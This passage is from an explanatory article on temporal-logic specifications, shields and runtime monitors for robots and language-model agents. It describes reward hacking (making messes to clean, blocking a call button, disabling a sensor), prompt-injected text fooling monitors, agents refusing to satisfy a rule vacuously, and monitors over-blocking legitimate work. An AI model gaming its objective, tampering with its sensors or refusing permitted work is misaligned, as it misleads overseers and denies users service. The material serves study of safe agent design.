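Finding the shortest formula that fits is NP-hard even for small fragments of the logic, so exact methods often run out of time and return nothing. Raha and colleagues propose an algorithm that generates simple formulas in order of size and then combines them with "and" and "or". In the example, F(o ∧ F X c) excludes the first failure and G¬w excludes the other two, so joining them with "and" gives a formula that fits. If the algorithm has to stop early, it can usually still return a formula that fits, and with more time it searches for shorter ones. It doesn't use the "until" operator.

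Whatever the algorithm, a few runs leave many formulas open. Take the two runs in the corridor that both end at the ward:

- success: ∅, ∅, {m}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {d}
- failure: ∅, ∅, {d}

All four formulas below are true of the success and false of the failure. They disagree about two other runs.

| Formula | Ward first, then pharmacy | Pharmacy only |
|---|---|---|
| F m | true | true |
| F m ∧ F d | true | false |
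| ¬d U m | false | true |
| F(m ∧ F d) | false | false |

An algorithm that prefers short formulas would choose F m, and the robot would drive to the pharmacy and stop. If the nurse marks both of the other runs as failures, only F(m ∧ F d) is left in the table. But F d ∧ (¬d U m), which forbids visiting the ward before the pharmacy, also fits all four runs. The robot never touched the wet floor in these runs, so they give no evidence about G¬w. To learn that rule from labelled runs, the algorithm needs one in which the robot touches the wet floor and the nurse marks the run as a failure.

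The same ambiguity arises when the robot learns a reward machine from its own experience. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for a delivery but doesn't know the rule behind it. It can store its runs with their rewards and search for the smallest machine that reproduces those rewards. If the machine later predicts a reward wrongly, the robot stores that run too and searches again.

From the two runs above, the robot can tell that one machine state isn't enough, because arriving at the ward earned 1 in one run and 0 in the other. A two-state machine that changes state at the pharmacy fits both runs. So does a two-state machine that ignores the pharmacy, switches state at every unlabelled cell, and gives the reward at the ward only after an even number of switches, because the robot entered one unlabelled cell on its way to the ward in the failed run and four in the successful one. This machine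 is the same size as the correct one, but it gives the wrong reward if, for instance, the robot leaves the pharmacy, goes back and then makes its delivery, because the robot then enters five unlabelled cells. Until the robot tries something like that, its rewards can't show which machine is correct.

### Degrees of belief

Since several formulas usually fit, a learner can keep all of them and give each a probability. With Bayesian inference, it starts with a prior probability P(φ) for each candidate formula and updates it after seeing demonstrations D:

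P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(D | φ).

The last factor is the probability that the teacher would have produced these demonstrations if φ were the task. It lets the robot learn from successful demonstrations alone, because a strict formula gains support when the teacher keeps obeying a rule that a looser formula doesn't impose.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.3 to F(m ∧ F d), where the order matters, and 0.7 to F m ∧ F d, where it doesn't. The nurse then demonstrates the task several times, visiting each place once and always starting with the pharmacy. How much the robot learns depends on how often it thinks she would start there if the order didn't matter.

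| Demonstrations | Order matters, if she would otherwise choose at random | Order matters, if she would go to the pharmacy first 95% of the time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.36 |

The last column would be right if every demonstration started in cell 4, where the pharmacy is next door. A robot that wrongly assumed a random choice would then be confident for no good reason. One demonstration from cell 2, in which the nurse skips the nearby ward and goes to the pharmacy, would give it more information than all five from cell 4.

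Shah and colleagues worked out how to plan with such probabilities. They consider both the teacher whose ordering may be a coincidence and experts who contradict each other. The case of the experts shows most clearly that "satisfying" several formulas at once can mean different things.

Say the robot has to visit the ward and the laundry room, and three members of staff have given it different instructions:

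- A, with probability 0.45: the ward, then the laundry room
- B, with probability 0.30: the laundry room, then the ward
- C, with probability 0.25: the laundry room, then the ward, without entering the kitchen.

If the robot visits each place once and goes to the ward first, it satisfies only A. If it goes to the laundry room first and avoids the kitchen, it satisfies B and C. Shah and colleagues' four criteria score these two runs as follows:

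| Criterion | What it counts | Ward first | Laundry first |
|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | 1 if the run satisfies the most probable formula, −1 if not | 1 | −1 |
| maximum coverage | formulas satisfied minus formulas violated | −1 | 1 |
| minimum regret | total probability of those satisfied minus that of those violated | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| chance constrained, with δ = 0.3 | the same, but only over the most probable formulas that together reach 1 − δ | 0.15 | −0.15 |

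Minimum regret, the criterion used in the earlier example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, chooses the run most likely to satisfy the true formula, which here is the laundry-first run, with a probability of 0.55. Maximum coverage also chooses this run, but it ignores the probabilities, so it would still do so if A's probability rose to 0.6, while minimum regret would switch. The chance-constrained criterion drops C because A and B already have a combined probability of 0.75. Despite its name, it limits the risk of failure to 0.3 only if one run can satisfy all the formulas it keeps. A and B conflict here, so the run it chooses has a 55% chance of violating the true formula.

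Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for instructions from several experts and minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations. They see the other two criteria mainly as ways to save computation when only a few of many formulas are likely.

The planner combines the automata of all the formulas into one reward machine. In one example, two formulas have automata with four and three states, which could give 12 combinations, but only five can occur. Each formula must consist of a safety part and a part that can be confirmed in finitely many steps, so the method excludes endless patrols. A real robot used the method to set a dinner table after inferring the task from human demonstrations.

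All four criteria are ways to choose among the formulas on the list. If the true formula isn't on it, more demonstrations will only make the robot more confident in the best of the wrong ones.

### When the labels are wrong

Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows which propositions are true at each step, as do nearly all the methods described so far. In a real hospital, a camera or sensor will sometimes report them wrongly, and even a correct formula then judges a run that didn't happen. The consequences depend on the type of error, as the delivery automaton shows:

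| Error | What the automaton does | Can a later label put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| misses the pharmacy | stays in "need medicine" | yes, the robot can try again |
| reports the pharmacy too early | moves to "need delivery", so the robot goes to the ward without medicine | no |
| misses the ward | stays in "need delivery" | yes, the robot can try again |
| reports the ward too early | moves to "done" and ends the episode | no |
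| misses the wet floor | treats the run as safe | only if the robot is still on it |
| reports a dry floor as wet | moves to "violated" and ends the episode | no |

The automaton records a visit to the pharmacy by permanently leaving the "need medicine" state, so a false report has the same lasting effect as a real visit. Small error rates therefore add up over long runs. If the moisture sensor wrongly reports a wet floor once in 10,000 steps, it is unlikely to disturb a six-move delivery. Over an eight-hour shift with one step per second, however, the chance of no false report is 0.9999²⁸⁸⁰⁰, or about 6%, so a robot that stayed dry would be marked as failing G¬w on about 94% of its shifts.

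The robot can limit the damage by treating the automaton state as uncertain. Suppose the formula has a proposition for "the package is on the tray", and the pharmacy loads the tray correctly 90% of the time. The tray sensor detects a package in 95% of cases where there is one, and reports one in 10% of cases where there isn't. If it reports nothing, the probability that the tray is loaded is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1/3.

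An ordinary automaton would treat the tray as empty. A robot that tracks the probability has a reason to check again. If a second, independent reading also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3%, and the robot can ask for a new package. But if the sensor missed the package because of a persistent fault, such as a dirty lens, the second reading will fail for the same reason, and the true probability is still a third.

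Wrong labels can also lead an algorithm to learn the wrong formula. If the sensor misses the pharmacy in one of the nurse's ten demonstrations, the recorded trace shows a successful delivery without m. F(m ∧ F d) is false of that trace, so an algorithm that has to fit every example will reject the correct formula. Raha and colleagues extend their method to noisy data by letting the formula misclassify a chosen fraction of the runs. With a tolerance of 10%, the algorithm can keep F(m ∧ F d) despite the bad trace. But it could also ignore a genuine exception, such as a morning when the nurse already had the medicine at the bedside and only needed the robot to come.

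## Does a formal objective prevent behaviour that nobody intended?

Suppose an office-cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 for every mess it removes. Li and colleagues repeat a well-known warning that such a robot may learn to make messes in order to clean them up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that removes the only mess in the room and then stops has a return of 1. A robot that then keeps making and removing a new mess every two steps has a return of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.3.

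The formula FG clean removes this incentive. It is true if the room is clean from some step on, so endless mess-making violates it, and a run scores at most 1 however much the robot cleans. Another formula can seem just as sensible and still allow the behaviour. G(mess → F clean), which requires every mess to be cleaned up eventually, lets the robot make and remove messes forever. A reward of 1 for every step at which the room is clean would also remove the incentive, without using logic, because it depends on the state of the room, as FG clean does, instead of the act of cleaning.

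Adalat and Belardinelli argue that the structure of formulas makes it easier to reason about an agent's goals and behaviour. Siu and colleagues found that people who only read a formula often misjudge it. However, software can check whether a policy satisfies a formula.

### Checking a policy against the formula

Once the designer fixes the robot's policy, only chance determines how the product of corridor and automaton evolves. Solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of cell and automaton state, then gives the probability of satisfying the delivery formula. A pair has value 1 if its automaton state is "done" and 0 if it is "violated". The value of any other pair is the average value of the pairs that can come next, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot can loop forever without finishing, the equations have several solutions, and the smallest one is correct.

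Suppose the robot slips onto the wet floor once in every 1,000 attempts to move left from cell 2. If it delivers by the shortest route, the equations give a 0.999 probability that a delivery succeeds. The probability that 100 test deliveries all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so testing would probably miss a risk that the calculation always includes.

Calculating whether a policy satisfies the formula requires correct probabilities and a model small enough to fit in a computer's memory. For a neural network that drives a car or controls a robot arm, researchers usually have to rely on test runs instead. Even a perfect calculation would not reveal that a policy satisfies the formula in a way nobody wanted.

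### Rules that never apply

Suppose patients can call the robot with a button, and the designer writes

G(request → F served).

A robot that parks in front of the button satisfies this formula with probability 1, because nobody can make a call. If a robot leaves the button clear but fails to answer 5% of calls, it satisfies the formula over a 20-call shift with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula will therefore prevent calls if it can.

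Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, because the formula holds only when no request is ever made. The racing boat could likewise meet all its lap conditions by never starting. A checker can detect vacuous satisfaction by replacing "served" with "false", which turns the formula into G ¬request. If a policy satisfies that formula too, its success is no evidence of good service. However, this test does not distinguish a quiet night on the ward from a blocked button, since neither produces any requests.

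The designer could add GF request, so that a run without calls fails. The robot can then press the button itself and answer its own calls, much like the robot that makes messes. If the designer forbids it to touch or block the button, it can still influence calls in other ways, such as by arriving so noisily that patients stop calling. The designer wants patients to call as often as they would if the robot didn't interfere. This requirement compares the trace with one that never happened, so no formula about a single trace can express it.

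Vacuous satisfaction also occurred when Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, asked language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, to locate functions and classes in 16 code repositories. One rule required every file name, identifier and number in the answer to have appeared in a tool's output. When the prompt told the model Gemma-4-31B to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of its runs that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of runs both satisfied the rule and gave a correct answer. Most of the gain came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain nothing to check. Requiring at least one file name would exclude bare refusals, but an agent could then satisfy the rule by naming any file it had opened.

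### Damage that no proposition records

Suppose a drip stand blocks the corridor at cell 4. The robot can push it over and drive on, or wait one step while a nurse moves it. The delivery formula has no proposition for the stand, so both runs satisfy the formula. A learner that maximises discounted reward would even push the stand over, because with γ = 0.9 the delivery is worth 0.59 without the wait and 0.53 with it.

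The designer can add a proposition k for "the robot has knocked over the drip stand" and require G¬k. That formula covers the stand but not the water jug next to it. A list of such prohibitions is hard to complete, even when someone has already written the rules down. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) turned the policies of three benchmarks for language-model agents into 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and checked the policies clause by clause for gaps. When they audited the results, they still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones. A written policy also leaves out whatever its writers took for granted.

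Another repair is to forbid all contact by default with G(contact → permitted), where "permitted" covers the floor, the lift buttons and the tray. The robot then has to avoid objects that nobody thought of. But it will also stop at a harmless curtain, and it can still wake every patient at night without touching anything.

### When the agent can change what its sensors report

If a move left from cell 2 slips with probability 0.1, no robot can deliver and stay dry with a probability above 0.9. But the robot learns from the labels, which it may be able to change. If it can scrape off its moisture sensor against the wall in cell 5, the label w is never true again, and the recorded trace satisfies the formula with probability 1. Unlike an accidental fault, removing the sensor raises the robot's score, so training makes it more likely.

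A sensor in the floor, out of the robot's reach, would solve the problem for this puddle. The designer can also require G working, where "working" means the moisture sensor passes a self-test. But the self-test is also a reading, and the robot may be able to influence it too.

For software agents, the evidence for a proposition is often text. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) checks tool calls against rules and takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the model can't make "the user has confirmed" true by claiming it. Outsiders can still place misleading text where a tool will return it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that allow payments and emails only to recipients known from earlier records. Planted text made unknown recipients count as known in 94% to 99% of the runs that the rules would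 otherwise have flagged. Accepting a recipient only from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made reduced this to zero, but it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the lookup tool.

### How a shield works

A shield leaves the objective as it is and restricts the agent's actions. To build one, the designer needs a safety formula, such as G¬w, and a model of where each action can lead. For the corridor, the computation goes as follows:

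1. Start with all the dry cells, 1 to 5.
2. Remove every cell in which each available action could lead out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more cells drop out. From any cell that is left, the robot can stay dry forever.
4. In each of these cells, block the actions that could lead out of the set.

The result depends on what the robot's moves can do:

| How the robot moves | Cells left | Blocked actions | Can it still deliver? |
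|---|---|---|---|
| every move succeeds | 1–5 | left from 1 | yes |
| any move from cell 1 may slide into cell 0 | 2–5 | left from 2 | no |
| a move left from cell 2 may overshoot into cell 0 | 1–5 | left from 1, left from 2 | no |

When cell 1 is slippery, the shield has to block the move into it, even though the cell itself is dry, because the robot can't leave it without risk. If the robot may overshoot from cell 2, the shield keeps the robot dry by making the delivery impossible.

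Rules about the order of events need the same computation on the product. Under the rule "never enter the ward before visiting the pharmacy", the shield blocks a move left from cell 2 while the automaton is in the state "need medicine" and allows it in the state "need delivery".

Alshiekh and co-workers proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. The agent can explore freely among the actions its shield allows, and it stays safe during training as well as afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the theory as well studied but notes that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom applied it. One obstacle is that it takes considerable expertise to model a realistic environment, leaving out the many details that don't matter for safety while keeping the ones that do.

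### Shields for uncertain models

The four steps treat a slip that happens once in a billion moves the same as one that happens once in ten. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead counts a policy as safe if it satisfies an LTL formula with at least a chosen probability. With a threshold of 0.85, the robot may make one delivery but not two. It stays dry with probability 0.9 if it makes one, and 0.81 if it makes two.

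The same paper notes that shields usually require known transition probabilities, which designers seldom have. Its method uses a range for each probability and requires the policy to meet the threshold even for the worst values in those ranges. Suppose the robot has slipped in 10 of 100 trial moves from cell 2. A 95% confidence interval for the slip probability is then about 6% to 17%. In the worst case, a delivery keeps the robot dry with probability 0.83, so the shield blocks it. After 100 slips in 1,000 trials, the interval is about 8% to 12%, the worst-case probability of staying dry is 0.88, and the shield allows one delivery. In the paper's experiments, agents likewise stayed safe and earned higher returns as the number of samples grew.

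But those 1,000 trials put the robot on the wet floor 100 times, so someone has to run them in a simulator or somewhere getting wet does no harm. A shield also can't protect against an outcome its model rules out. If the designer assumes that every move succeeds, the shield allows the move left from cell 2, and the robot gets wet in one attempt in ten.

### Temporal rules for tool calls

Since 2025, several groups have checked the tool calls of language-model agents against temporal rules. Each call is one step of the trace. "Confirm before paying" becomes G(pay → O confirm), where O means "at some point up to now". This formula lets one confirmation cover every later payment, so a stricter rule must also require the confirmation to name the same payee and amount. Before each call runs, a monitor checks whether adding it to the trace would break a rule and, if so, blocks the call. Unlike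 the corridor's shield, such a monitor usually has no model of what could happen next.

Most of the tests use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent has a written policy that forbids certain actions, but many of the tools will still carry out a forbidden call.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses an automatic solver to check each tool call while the model is producing it, and makes the model try again if the call breaks a rule. On airline tasks without the system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of runs and GPT-5 in 29%. With the system, neither model broke any rules, and success rates rose from 42.0% to 43.5% for Claude and from 38.0% to 42.8% for GPT-5. In 17 shop tasks where the customer pushed for something forbidden, Claude complied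 in 29% of runs without the system and in none with it.

These success rates count a run as a success only if it has no violation, so any run in which the unguarded agent completed the task by breaking a rule already counted as a failure. The figures therefore can't show how many such tasks the guarded agent no longer completes. The perfect compliance shows that the blocking works, but not that the rules capture the written policy, because the system enforces the same rules that define a violation.

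Yu and colleagues tested an agent that used Gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, and measured violations with a separate set of reference rules. The share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. On airline tasks, the total number of these calls dropped from 353 to 116, but the number that complied hardly changed, from 119 to 113. The starting figure of 66.3% depends on how one reads the policy's clause on customer confirmation, and a more permissive reading lowers it to 36.8%. On 16 harmless banking tasks from another benchmark, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8% with the rules in place, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

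### The cost in completed tasks

He and colleagues count tasks completed with violations separately from those completed without, which makes the trade-off between completing tasks and obeying the rules easier to see. In their system, the model first writes a plan, and a program verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. A monitor then checks the actual calls, and the model can consult the plan when the monitor blocks one. The table shows the results on 43 long tasks that involve files, documents and a command line.

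| Model | Completed, unguarded | Completed without a violation, unguarded | Completed with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with the system broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 8 tasks with the system and 13 without it, but only 5 of those 13 were free of violations. Whether completing fewer tasks is a loss depends on how much a task is worth if the agent broke a rule to finish it. He et al. conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off". Their airline results fit that conclusion better, since Opus completed 88% of those tasks with the system and 64% without it.

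Verifying the plan was not enough by itself, because verification can be incomplete and a model may depart from its plan. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 42% until He and colleagues added the monitor.

Badly chosen rules can block a lot of legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o against general rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Each run had only one user message, so the user had no chance to approve anything and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Because the runs were recorded, the experiment couldn't measure how many tasks such blocking would have ruined. In Yu and colleagues' work, a language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the authentication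 tools, so an agent could comply only by doing nothing.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that four simple checks raised the success rate of an older model, gpt-4o-mini, on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from checking whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. That rule mostly concerns the booking's current state, not the order of the agent's calls, so the result is weak evidence for temporal rules. Another check had a precision of 5%, so about 19 of every 20 calls it blocked were legitimate.

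The evidence that enforcement works is still limited, because all these results come from the systems' own developers and most come from the same two simulated businesses.

### Steps that have to come later

A monitor can block a call, but it can't make the agent take a skipped step. One of He and colleagues' rules, G(write → F read), requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The read could always still come later, so the monitor has no call to block. Such omissions were common in *MANTRA*, a 2026 benchmark that tested six models on 285 tasks with rules about which steps must come before or after others. It reports that none of the models reached very high compliance, and that 76% of the failed checks involved a call that the agent never made.

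He and colleagues handle follow-up steps in the plan. Their verifier accepts a plan only if the read occurs on every path to a successful end, and the system checks for unfinished duties when the agent declares the task complete.

Stopping an agent that keeps breaking a rule can lower its overall compliance. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with arithmetic tools, scoring each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. When the monitor blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist on making it, average compliance rose for five models. When the monitor ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, three models scored lower than they had without a monitor.

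Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping partway through a procedure can cause harm. Suppose an airline agent has cancelled a customer's flight, and the monitor then blocks the refund because nobody has confirmed the amount. If the run ends there, the agent has followed the confirmation rule, but the customer has lost both the flight and the money.
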